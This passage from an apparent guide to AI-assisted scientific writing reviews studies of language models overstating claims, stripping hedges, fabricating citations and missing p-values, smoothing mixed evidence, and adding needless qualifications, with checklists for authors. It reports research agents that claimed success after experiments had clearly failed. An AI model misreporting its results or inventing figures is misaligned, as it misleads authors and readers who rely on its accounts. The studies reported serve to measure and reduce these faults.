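| --- | --- | --- |
| Too strong | Text-message reminders dramatically reduce missed appointments in primary care. | The gap could be as small as 2 points, and the trial covered one clinic. |
| Matched | At one clinic, text-message reminders reduced missed appointments from 19% to 12% (95% interval for the difference, 2 to 12 points). | The place, the size and the uncertainty all come from the trial. |
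| Too weak | Patients who received reminders missed fewer appointments, although unmeasured differences between the groups may explain this. | Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and the interval already allows for those. |

The matched claim can use the causal verb "reduced", without "may" or "suggests", because the researchers assigned the reminders at random. If patients had signed up for reminders themselves, the third claim would be the right one, since people who sign up may already be more organised. So nobody can tell whether a claim is too weak or too strong just from its wording or the number of hedges in it.

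The strength of claims also differs between fields. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. A phrase that sounds timid in a mathematics paper may be normal in sociology.

James and colleagues did a similar exercise with a real claim about how training changes a language model's internal representations of sentences. They kept the evidence fixed, reworded the claim by hand, and had a model trained on claims from AI papers score each version from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). A version saying that the researchers "formally prove" the effect scored 0.85, because the paper contained measurements and no proof. A version that called the effect one of several at work scored 0.1. The scale measures only overstatement,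 so a sentence that withdrew the finding altogether could score as well as the most careful version. This is a problem for anyone who uses such a tool to decide when to stop revising.

### Asking for compelling prose

Authors often ask a model to make a paragraph more persuasive. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested how such requests affect a paragraph's claims. Paper Pilot is a set of writing rules and approval steps for use with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. For the test, they wrote three suitably hedged paragraphs and the data behind them, then asked two OpenAI models to make each paragraph "more polished and compelling" for a leading journal. A program compared the two versions and counted a revision as having drifted if it added a number that was not in the data, added a superlative or promotional comparison, or removed a hedge.

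Without Paper Pilot's rules, all 45 revisions drifted. GPT-4o mini added 54 superlatives and removed 96 hedges in 30 revisions, while GPT-5.2, the newer model, added two superlatives and removed 55 hedges in 15. An author would probably notice a new "dramatically" sooner than a missing "may". With a short version of the rules in the prompt, 19 of GPT-4o mini's 30 revisions (63%) and 9 of GPT-5.2's 15 (60%) still drifted. The rules stopped both models from adding superlatives but not from removing hedges.

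This was a small test on synthetic text, with invented data and models from a single company. The program counted even one missing hedge as drift, whether or not the hedge was useful. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often drift would mislead a reader of a real paper. The direction of the change is more believable, and it fits the 23% fall in hedges that *SciZoom* (2026) reports for machine-learning abstracts since language models came into use.

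Writing agents overstate their own results too. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at automated research, describes models that reported success after experiments had clearly failed. The models also exaggerated the importance of the work while outlining and revising. They relied on reports written during the experiments without going back to the raw logs.

### Asking for support that does not exist

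Jha and colleagues' best evidence comes from a test of citations. They gave the same two models four real papers and asked for a related-work passage on six subtopics, with at least one citation for each. None of the papers supported the last two subtopics, so a careful writer would have said so.

When GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were told to cite only the supplied papers and to insert a placeholder wherever evidence was missing, they marked 88 of 90 gaps and fabricated none of 168 citations. Without these rules, they marked none of the 90 gaps. GPT-4o mini covered the unsupported subtopics in confident prose with no citations. GPT-5.2 tried to provide citations, but 34 of the 135 works it cited (25%) were fabricated. Most of these had a real identifier attached to the wrong authors or year.

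The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the rules. The prompt without them invited the models to use any literature they knew and required an identifier for every citation, which is close to asking for identifiers from memory. Still, an author who tells a model to "add a citation to every sentence" is making much the same request.

A similar test with invented data asked the models for results sections that included quantities missing from the data, such as a p-value. GPT-4o mini made up a number for all 60 missing quantities, and GPT-5.2 for 22 of 30. The rules cut these counts to 16 and zero. The rules worked less well when the researchers replied that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders. GPT-4o mini then filled 26 of 36 gaps with made-up numbers, and GPT-5.2 filled 2 of 24.

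Paper Pilot also has eight points at which the author must approve the work before it continues: the scope, the literature, the methods, the evidence, the claims, any recommendations from an AI reviewer, each section and the final manuscript. Each point has conditions for stopping. The claims step, for example, fails if the text contains a fabricated result, an overclaim, an unsupported comparison or an unmarked inference. Later revisions fail if they remove signs of uncertainty without approval or present an assumption as a fact.

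Nobody has tested whether these steps improve papers, because the experiments used only the short version of the writing rules. No software enforces the steps yet, so authors have to hold themselves to them. All eight would be a lot of work for a short paper, and the claims step is probably the one most worth keeping.

### Conclusions drawn from many sources

A model can also overstate the evidence by turning mixed findings into one firm conclusion. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. They had seven systems write research reports with citations and picked out the main conclusions. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support and another for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A third model scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

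On the largest of four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading. The share was 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more that they checked, so the true shares may well be lower, but this disagreement is unlikely to explain such large differences between systems.

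Models repeatedly combined findings that nobody had tested together, such as the speed gains from several separate techniques. They also repeatedly extended a result from one setting to all settings and used final-sounding phrases such as "definitively proves". Asking which of two approaches looked more promising tended to produce smoother answers, perhaps because a model that has to justify a choice leaves out the evidence against it.

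GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short excerpts in the search results. So the researchers tried giving each model the full documents, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that still scored 3 or more.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
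| --- | --- | --- |
| The original request, with web search | 29% | 61% |
| The same, plus instructions on matching claims to evidence | 26% | 44% |
| The full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| The full text plus the instructions | 12% | 25% |

Telling a model to be careful has a limited effect when the prompt doesn't include the evidence. Authors who want claims that match the evidence should paste in the results or the cited papters along with the instruction. The score was designed to catch claims that are too strong, so the table doesn't show whether the instructions also made the models too cautious.

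### Asking a model to satisfy reviewers

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines excessive caution. The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT, so no chatbot had shaped the originals. They had twelve models revise each paragraph so that it would "hold up under peer review", giving them only the paragraph and a phrase describing where in the paper it came from.

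The researchers call a change defensive if it narrows or questions a claim without support in the material the writer received. They call added doubts of this kind ungrounded qualifications. These include statements that the results don't establish a conclusion, limitations that the source never mentions, and phrases that confine a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. A language model counted these qualifications. To test the model, the researchers planted sentences of known types in the text. It recognised 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other planted sentences.

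The table shows nine of the twelve models. A claim counts as softened if the revision made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision described it as unproven, untrue or true only in a narrower form.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
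| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added roughly one ungrounded qualification per paragraph. It also added the most when it wrote new paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and every reported result, so missing results don't fully explain these qualifications.

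Singha Roy and colleagues' study also included GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models. The Claude models overstated about twice as many conclusions as GPT-5.6 Sol but added no more than a third as many ungrounded qualifications. The tasks were very different, and three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison suggests that a model may overstate less partly because it hedges everything. An author choosing a model should look at both kinds of error.

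The request mattered as much as the model. Liao and colleagues tried nine wordings, and these are some of the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a leading conference | 11% | 0% |
| Maximise the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
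| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

When the researchers asked only for polishing, none of the twelve models added more ungrounded qualifications than the authors had. Models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and this was true even of Claude Opus 5.5. Asking for the highest chance of acceptance had a much smaller effect, so the models seem to respond more to expected criticism than to the stakes.

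Even when asked to state claims as strongly as the evidence warrants, GPT-6 Astra softened 31% of them. It had only one paragraph to work from and couldn't know what the rest of the paper showed, the same problem Singha Roy and colleagues ran into with instructions alone. In summaries of research papers, however, asking for accuracy made chatbots about twice as likely to overgeneralise, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*.

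Polishing may not be safe even if it adds no doubts. Liao and colleagues counted the qualifications that a model added but not the hedges it removed, and removing hedges was the main fault in Paper Pilot's test. Models can also change a text's meaning considerably when they edit it, as *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found with essays.

Doubts accumulate when a model revises a paragraph repeatedly. Liao and colleagues had models criticise a paragraph as a reviewer would and then revise it, for three rounds. After the first round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25% of the paper's claims and GPT-5.6 Sol 18%, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. The paragraphs eventually grew to two or three times their initial length. In later rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 added material that wasn't in the original paragraph, including citations to work published after the paper.

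### Whether the added doubts were right

A model that weakens a claim may be correcting an exaggeration. To find out, two PhD students checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. The claims came from revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and they included all 46 that the counting model had marked as retracted. The students didn't know which model had written the text or what it had been asked to do.

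Both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. None of the 18 concerned a claim that both students thought the paper supported. The papers had already passed peer review, so GPT-6 Astra had found exaggerations that the reviewers let through.

One paper introduced ALTI, a method for showing which words in a text led to a model's answer, and said that it scored well on some datasets because they were simpler. GPT-6 Astra replied that the comparisons didn't isolate the effect of input length. The students agreed, because the paper had never separated length from the datasets' other features. Another paper claimed that the journal eLife's plain-language summaries simplify research more than others do. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". That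 change was unnecessary because the paper's readability scores confirmed the claim, but the model couldn't have known this from the one paragraph it had seen.

The added qualifications did much worse. The students judged 60 of them, 36 written by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

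The student check also suggests that the retraction rates in the tables above are too high, since only 28 of the 46 claims got even one student's vote. The check covered only one model and one request. Still, the difference between the two kinds of change is useful to an author. If a revision says that a claim doesn't hold, the author should go back to the results, because the model may well have found a real weakness. The author can usually delete a vague new sentence about what the findings "do not by themselves establish" if the paper already states its real limits.

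### AI reviewers and human readers

An author might use an AI reviewer to choose between a plain version of a passage and a cautious one. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score paragraphs out of 10. The paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra revised to address a reviewer's concerns scored 1.2 points higher overall, and 1.8 points higher for soundness, than its polished versions of the same paragraphs.

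To test whether the qualifications were responsible, the researchers had another model delete only the qualifying words from 144 of these revisions, written by four models. The overall score fell by 0.8 points on average, although most of the qualifications the students had checked were redundant. The score fell more when the deletions were longer, so some of the drop may come from missing content.

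Four PhD students each read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6 Astra, half of them polished and half revised to address a reviewer's concerns. They rated the polished paragraphs easier to read (5.75 out of 7, compared with 5.05). The revised paragraphs were more cautious, took more effort to read, and made the authors seem less certain (3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.4). The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the qualifications seem to have slowed them down without misleading them. The study had only four readers and needs repeating with experts in each paper's subject.

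A larger study seems to contradict the AI scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 reword 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in a more confident and a more cautious style, keeping the content the same as far as possible. Six AI reviewers then scored both versions. Each scored the confident version higher 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21% of the papers and only the cautious version of 3%. In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores.

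The kind of caution probably explains most of the difference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, and phrases such as "appears challenging" expressed doubt without giving a reason. The qualifications in Liao and colleagues' study named something the evidence didn't show, and the AI reviewers had instructions to check whether the claims matched the evidence. So an AI reviewer may give higher scores for a specific-sounding limit and lower scores for a general lack of confidence. This explanation needs testing, because the two studies used different reviewers and one study scored whole papers.

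In either case, the score changed even though the research stayed the same. A higher score from an AI reviewer is therefore a poor reason to add or remove a qualification.

### Comparing the claims before and after a revision

A model revising a paragraph can make some claims stronger and others weaker, so the author needs a record of the original claims. Paper Pilot keeps 13 fields for each claim, including an identifier, the type of evidence, who approved the claim and when. A single author needs to record only the claim, its evidence and its limits.

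1. Before the revision, copy each claim in the paragraph into a list.
2. Add the limits that apply to each claim, such as who took part and what nobody measured.
3. Give the model this list with the paragraph. Ask it to keep every claim at its present strength and to put any doubts in a separate note.
4. Find each claim in the new version and mark it as unchanged, stronger, weaker, narrower, withdrawn or missing.
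5. For each change, look for something in the evidence or limits that justifies it. If there is nothing, restore the original claim.
6. Check any sentence in the new version that matches nothing on the list, since it may contain a new claim or a new doubt.

None of these studies tested step 3 in this form. It combines Singha Roy and colleagues' finding that instructions work best alongside the evidence with Liao and colleagues' finding that a model's objections are often worth reading even when its revised paragraph is not. For the reminder trial, the comparison might look like this:

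| Claim before | Evidence and limits | After the revision | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders reduced missed appointments from 19% to 12% | Randomised trial at one clinic; the gap could be 2 to 12 points | "Reminders dramatically reduced missed appointments" | Stronger, with no new evidence; restore |
| Reminders could help some patients start treatment sooner | Earlier studies of delays; the trial didn't record when treatment began | "Reminders help patients start treatment sooner" | Stronger; restore "could" and "some" |
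| Younger patients replied to more messages | The software's count of replies by age | "Younger patients appeared to reply to more messages" | Weaker, although the software counted the replies; restore |
| Patients had been missing appointments because they forgot | None; nobody asked them | "The trial did not establish why patients missed appointments" | Withdrawn, and rightly; keep |
| – | The paper already says that the trial covered one clinic | "Further work is needed to confirm whether these results generalise" | New but redundant; delete |

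A search for words like "dramatically" and "may" would find the changes in the first two rows. It wouldn't show whether the model was right in the fourth, which you can only know if you remember that nobody asked the patients.

A model can do a first pass at step 4. Liao and colleagues had two other models repeat the tracking of 762 claims, and the models gave the same label as the original tracker 73% and 81% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a claim had been weakened or retracted, which matters little here because the author has to look at the claim either way.

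Models seem less reliable at step 5. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether a summary of the paper's evidence supported each claim, and two PhD students labelled 40 of the claims from the same material. Both students agreed with 9 of the model's 12 "supported" labels, but with none of its 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" labels. A stronger model might do better, as GPT-6 Astra's retractions suggest. Until there is better evidence, an author who asks a model which claims are too strong should check each answer against the results before weakening a claim.

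## Generic sentences and misplaced emphasis

A paper whose claims all match the evidence can still contain sentences with almost no content or emphasize the wrong result. Language models are prone to both faults. Checking claims one at a time won't reveal either, because every sentence can be true.

### A test for generic sentences

A generic sentence could stand unchanged in many other papers because it says nothing specific to this one. The discussion section of the imaginary reminder trial might open with four of them:

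> Missed appointments remain a major challenge for healthcare systems worldwide. Recent advancements in digital communication offer promising opportunities to address this problem. Our findings highlight the potential of text-message reminders to improve attendance. However, further research is needed to explore their effectiveness in diverse settings.

The sentences about missed appointments and digital communication would fit equally well in a paper on online booking. "Our findings highlight the potential" would still fit if the reminders had had half the effect, and almost any trial report could end with the call for further research.

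One way to spot a generic sentence is to ask whether it could appear unchanged in another paper on the same topic. Some sentences that could still belong, such as "All patients gave written consent", which appears in thousands of papers but reports a fact that could have been otherwise. So it also helps to ask what the researchers would have had to do or find for the sentence to be false. It's hard to think of a result that would make "our findings highlight the potential of text-message reminders" false, unless reminders made attendance worse.

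### Why models write them

Language models tend to produce probable wording, so they often write sentences that would fit thousands of papers. The figure that would make such a sentence specific may exist only in the author's files.

If the prompt doesn't include that figure, the model can only be vague or make something up. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT wrote medical abstracts from little more than a title and the journal's style. Reviewers found them vaguer and more formulaic than real abstracts, as expected, since the model had no results to report. Telling a model to "be more specific" without supplying the facts encourages it to invent them, as Jha and colleagues' models did with missing p-values. The detailed notes that reduced errors in methods sections are probably the best remedy here too.

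Editing with a language model can also remove specific details. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared human and machine revisions of 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT. The models often cut anecdotes and examples, and their edits moved the essays in the same direction whichever company had made the model. When asked to expand a student's paragraph that mentioned the film *Back to the Future*, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the film and wrote that "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement drives innovation across industries". The student's own opening sentence was also vague, so the model was not the only source of the vagueness.

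### Set phrases before and after ChatGPT

*SciZoom* compares the abstracts of 16,754 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release with those of 28,192 later ones. The table lists some of the phrases whose use rose most, with the share of abstracts that contain each.

| Phrase | Before | After | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "existing methods often" | 0.06% | 0.62% | 10.3 times |
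| "recent advancements in" | 0.11% | 1.02% | 9.5 times |
| "extensive experiments across" | 0.10% | 0.97% | 9.5 times |
| "novel framework that" | 0.15% | 1.22% | 8.2 times |
| "address this gap" | 0.15% | 0.93% | 6.2 times |

The increases are large, but the phrases are still rare. Even "novel framework that" appears in only about one abstract in 80. These phrases are also extreme cases, since formulaic phrases as a group became 1.76 times as frequent at NeurIPS, one of the four conferences.

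SciZoom reports that hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. At average abstract length, that is a drop from about one hedge per three abstracts to one per four. The researchers argue that a change in the field's norms would also have made assertive words more common, so a fall in hedges without that rise points to language models. That argument is fairly weak, because authors could have dropped hedges for other reasons, such as reporting more benchmark scores, which leave less to hedge. The researchers claim only that the pattern is consistent with model use. They limit the finding to machine learning, and they didn't adjust for changes in topic or know which authors had used a model.

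Running existing text through a model gives better evidence about the cause. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that "it is important to note" became about seven times as frequent after a model modified the text. But in the study's collection of real papers, the phrases that rose most included "uniquely identify individual people", which reads like part of a conference's ethics checklist, and conference requirements can also make papers formulaic.

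### What professional writers and editors mark

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had 18 professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The writers made 8,035 edits and sorted them into seven categories. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, redundant explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. The other categories were overwrought prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense. The proportions were similar for all three models. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the passages they marked overlapped by 0.57 on average, where 1 would be complete overlap.

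Paragraphs that the writers rated highly needed fewer corrections for clichés and awkward wording than lower-rated ones, but about as many for redundant explanation and missing detail. Fluent prose is therefore poor evidence that a paragraph has much content. These paragraphs came from short pieces of fiction and magazine writing, however, where an editor can make up a missing detail.

News articles and short factual answers are somewhat closer to research papers. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 specialists in fields such as writing and linguistics what makes a text "slop", the popular term for low-quality AI prose. Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in a mix of human and machine texts. An agreement score of 0 means no better than chance, as with Cohen's kappa.

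| Fault | What the copy-editors looked for | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density | Too little content for the length | 0.55 |
| Relevance | Content that doesn't serve the topic or request | 0.24 |
| Factuality | Inaccurate statements | 0.75 |
| Bias | Opinion where it doesn't belong, or none where it does | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and templated sentences | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Poor sentence structure or organisation | 0.51 |
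| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language | 0.24 |

The copy-editors marked much the same passages, with overlaps of 0.64 to 0.80, but barely agreed on whether a whole text was slop. Problems with relevance, density and tone best predicted whether an editor called a text slop. Generic sentences usually have problems with relevance and density, so they probably bother readers more than an occasional "delve" does.

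Models were poor at finding these faults. Given the same guide, the copy-editors called about a third of the texts slop, while GPT-5 called 8% slop. GPT-5 also found only about a tenth of the text the copy-editors had marked. Newer models may do better. "Could this sentence appear in another paper?" is also a clearer question than "Is this slop?", but neither study tried asking it.

Searching for suspicious words is not a reliable way to find generic sentences. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), experienced readers sometimes mistook human writing for AI text. They mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for these mistakes, typically because the human author used a word like "crucial". An author who deletes every "crucial" may lose good sentences and keep generic ones that use plainer words.

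### Rewriting a generic paragraph

Here is the opening of the reminder trial's discussion again, this time with facts from the researchers' records:

> Patients who received a text message 48 hours before each appointment missed 12% of their appointments, while patients who received usual care missed 19% (95% interval for the difference, 2 to 12 points). The trial took place at one clinic and left out 31 people who had no mobile phone. We did not record whether patients' health improved.

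The 19% replaces "a major challenge", and the 12% and its interval replace "the potential". The paragraph identifies a group that the trial couldn't help instead of calling for research in "diverse settings". The sentence about digital communication has no replacement because it added nothing to the argument.

A model couldn't have written this paragraph from the generic one. The author first has to go through the draft, write beside each generic sentence the fact it stands in for, and delete the sentence if there isn't one. A model can then safely help with the wording.

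### Accurate sentences, wrong emphasis

A paper can be specific and accurate and still mislead readers through what it puts first, what it mentions briefly and what it omits. Medical researchers call this spin. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a distorted presentation of results that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. Examples include leaving out an outcome that failed or presenting a secondary outcome first.

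People were putting spin on trial results long before language models. According to the same paper, manual checks have found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials, 12 of which stressed secondary outcomes. Language models learn to write about trials partly from abstracts like these.

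*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints two versions of an abstract about a breast cancer trial with 400 patients. Both give the same figures for the main outcome, which was the time until the disease progressed. The median was 5.4 months with treatment A and 3.4 months with the comparison drug, but the overall difference could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.43). The published conclusion was that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other drug. Other researchers rewrote the abstract to remove the spin. They concluded that treatment A was "not more effective", and added that 35.4% of the patients on it had died, compared with 33.5% of the others. Even the rewritten conclusion goes slightly too far, since the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit.

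Yun and colleagues gave 30 such pairs to 22 models and asked them to rate how beneficial each treatment seemed, from 0 to 10. Spin had raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points in an earlier study, and it raised every model's ratings by more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected spin with 97% accuracy when asked to look for it, yet spin still raised its ratings by about 2.5 points. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but an author whose notes favour the flattering result should still expect a model's draft to favour it too, unless the prompt asks about spin directly.

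### What models treat as important

Models can also emphasise different information than experts would. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise documents in 10 to 200 words, on the assumption that a model first drops the information it treats as least important. Eighteen experts rated the importance of the same kinds of information, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the models' rankings (0.24 on average).

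For abstracts of medical trials, physicians rated the importance of significant statistical results 5 out of 5, while the models' summaries corresponded to a rating of about 2.5. For discussion sections in astrophysics papers, the models rated the broader context 4.6 and the experts rated it 2.4. Prose that keeps the background and drops the numbers tends to be generic. However, the astrophysicists also agreed little with one another (0.16), so part of the mismatch reflects the lack of a settled answer about what matters most in a discussion section.

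When GPT-4o rated the importance of information directly, its ratings matched the experts' ratings better than its summaries did (0.53 compared with 0.25). A model may therefore list sensible priorities and then write a text that doesn't follow them.

Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, found something similar with reviewers who didn't know who had written each answer. Ten specialists each answered a clinical question in 200 to 300 words, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet answered the same questions in early 2025. Claude Sonnet's answers scored about as well as the specialists' for correctness, completeness and conciseness, but reviewers preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 comparisons. When reviewers explained how they had picked out the text written by a person, they mentioned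 its focus most often. One complained that a sample was "oddly surgery-heavy". The models had worked only from abstracts, which may explain some of this, and one reviewer found a GPT-4o answer more useful than the specialist's because it gave dosing ranges.

Limitations sections have a related problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models tended to emphasize the same limitations, while experts named different ones that complemented each other. A model's list may be reasonable but leave out a weakness that only a specialist would notice. Human authors set a low standard, though. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of biomedical papers don't discuss limitations at all.

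### Two short medical reviews

Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, tested whether ChatGPT-5 would introduce subtle errors into a review written from sound notes. They gave it six bullet points on placenta percreta, a dangerous condition in which the placenta extends through the wall of the womb, and asked for 400 to 500 words with references.

The last bullet point in the notes was a deliberate trap. It contained the false claim that well-prepared ordinary hospitals could now treat the condition, when patients still need a specialist centre. This claim was based on advances in surgery and on some researchers' view that the condition arises from a fault in the womb and not from an invading placenta.

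The review read well, and all nine references were appropriate, but three statements were wrong. ChatGPT-5 wrote that the new theory had already influenced surgery, and that blocking certain pelvic arteries kept patients more stable, although doctors generally consider the benefit limited. It also repeated the dangerous advice about ordinary hospitals. When asked to check the text, it noted that the review referred only to well-prepared hospitals and called this "consistent with current thinking".

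Matsubara and colleagues describe their inputs as medically correct, but the worst error was already in the notes. The prompt also dictated the conclusion that surgery had become safer. The test shows a model elaborating on an author's mistake without flagging it, which Matsubara and colleagues call premise amplification. It is weak evidence that models distort correct notes.

Their second test, on high cholesterol, is a better example of misplaced emphasis. ChatGPT-5 concluded that the condition calls for "patience rather than urgency", which is reasonable advice for many patients. But the review never mentioned familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form that affects one person in 300 to 500 and can be fatal without early, intensive treatment.

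Matsubara and colleagues call this a "humble experiment" that can't support firm conclusions. It covered two short texts by one model, and the specialists who judged them knew that ChatGPT had written them. Nobody tested whether a junior doctor with the same notes would have made the same mistakes. The study can't show how often such errors happen, but it suggests asking of any recommendation which patients it would be wrong for.

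### Comparing space with importance

To check the emphasis of a draft, an author can rank the main points before rereading it, including the limits and any group the conclusion doesn't fit. The next step is to count the words the draft spends on each point. For a 300-word discussion of the reminder trial, the result might be:

| Point | Author's rank | Words in the draft | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
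| Reminders reduced missed appointments from 19% to 12% | 1 | 35, in the second paragraph | Move to the opening |
| The trial left out 31 people without mobile phones | 2 | 0 | Add beside the recommendation |
| The trial didn't record patients' health | 3 | 10, in the last sentence | Move up beside the main result |
| Younger patients replied to more messages | 4 | 130 | Cut to one sentence |
| Digital health care is growing | Not ranked | 125 | Delete |

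Every sentence in this draft could be true, yet a reader would probably remember it as a paper about young people and their phones. Word counts are only a rough guide to emphasis, since a minor technical point may take a paragraph to explain and a serious limitation may need only one sentence. A limitation is also more useful next to the claim it limits than at the end of the section.

The conclusion needs its own check, because many people read little else. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's o1 model judged whether 250 cancer trials had achieved their main aim, first from the abstract's conclusion alone and later from the whole abstract. From the conclusion alone, o1 judged ten unsuccessful trials successful. Six of those conclusions never mentioned the main outcome, and two were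 misleading only because the model couldn't tell which treatment was the new one. An author can show the conclusion to a colleague, or paste it into a new chat, and ask what the main result was and whom it applies to.

Correcting the proportions by hand is probably best, since repeated feedback to the models didn't fix them in Şahinuç and colleagues' test. An author can move a paragraph or delete 125 words in a minute, without the risk that a model will reword the claims.

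## Editing the language

Once an author has decided what a paper claims and emphasizes, the remaining work is on the wording. Researchers use language models most for this work, and the evidence that the models help is also better here than for other writing tasks. Authors writing in a second language have the most to gain, but they may also be the least likely to notice when a reworded sentence slightly changes a claim.

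### How readers rate edited text

For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk asked GPT-3.5 to improve each of 3,000 paragraphs from 2022 language-technology papers, mostly from the introductions. To keep the prompts realistic, they asked colleagues and students which ones they used on their own writing. The ten they chose ranged from "Improve the following" to requests for better coherence or grammar.

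Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 original texts with their edited versions. Each researcher read 20 pairs and two researchers read each pair, for 400 comparisons in total. They used a four-point scale with no neutral option to rate which text better fitted statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently".

| Quality | Average preference for the edited text (from −2 to 2) | Cohen's d | Rough share of ratings favouring the edited text |
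| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 | 65% |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 | 55% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 | 54% |

Cohen's d is the average preference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The last column converts it into a share by assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, so the percentages are approximate. The preference on clarity is real but modest, since readers would still have favoured the original in about a third of cases. The difference in trustworthiness could be due to chance (p = 0.054).

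The study probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. Miletić and Falk picked the 200 pairs by hand from the 300 whose two versions differed most, leaving out pairs with obvious machine artefacts. An author who pastes in an already decent paragraph may see less improvement. GPT-3.5 is now very old, though, and a current model may well do better. The readers all worked in one field, and Miletić and Falk call the study a pilot.

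Nobody asked the readers whether the edited text kept its meaning. That matters because, as Miletić and Falk note, GPT-3.5 often removed references when improving a passage. Removing citations probably makes a paragraph read more smoothly, but it leaves the claims unsupported.

### What a readability score measures

One of the best-known readability scores, the Flesch reading-ease score, uses this formula:

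Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

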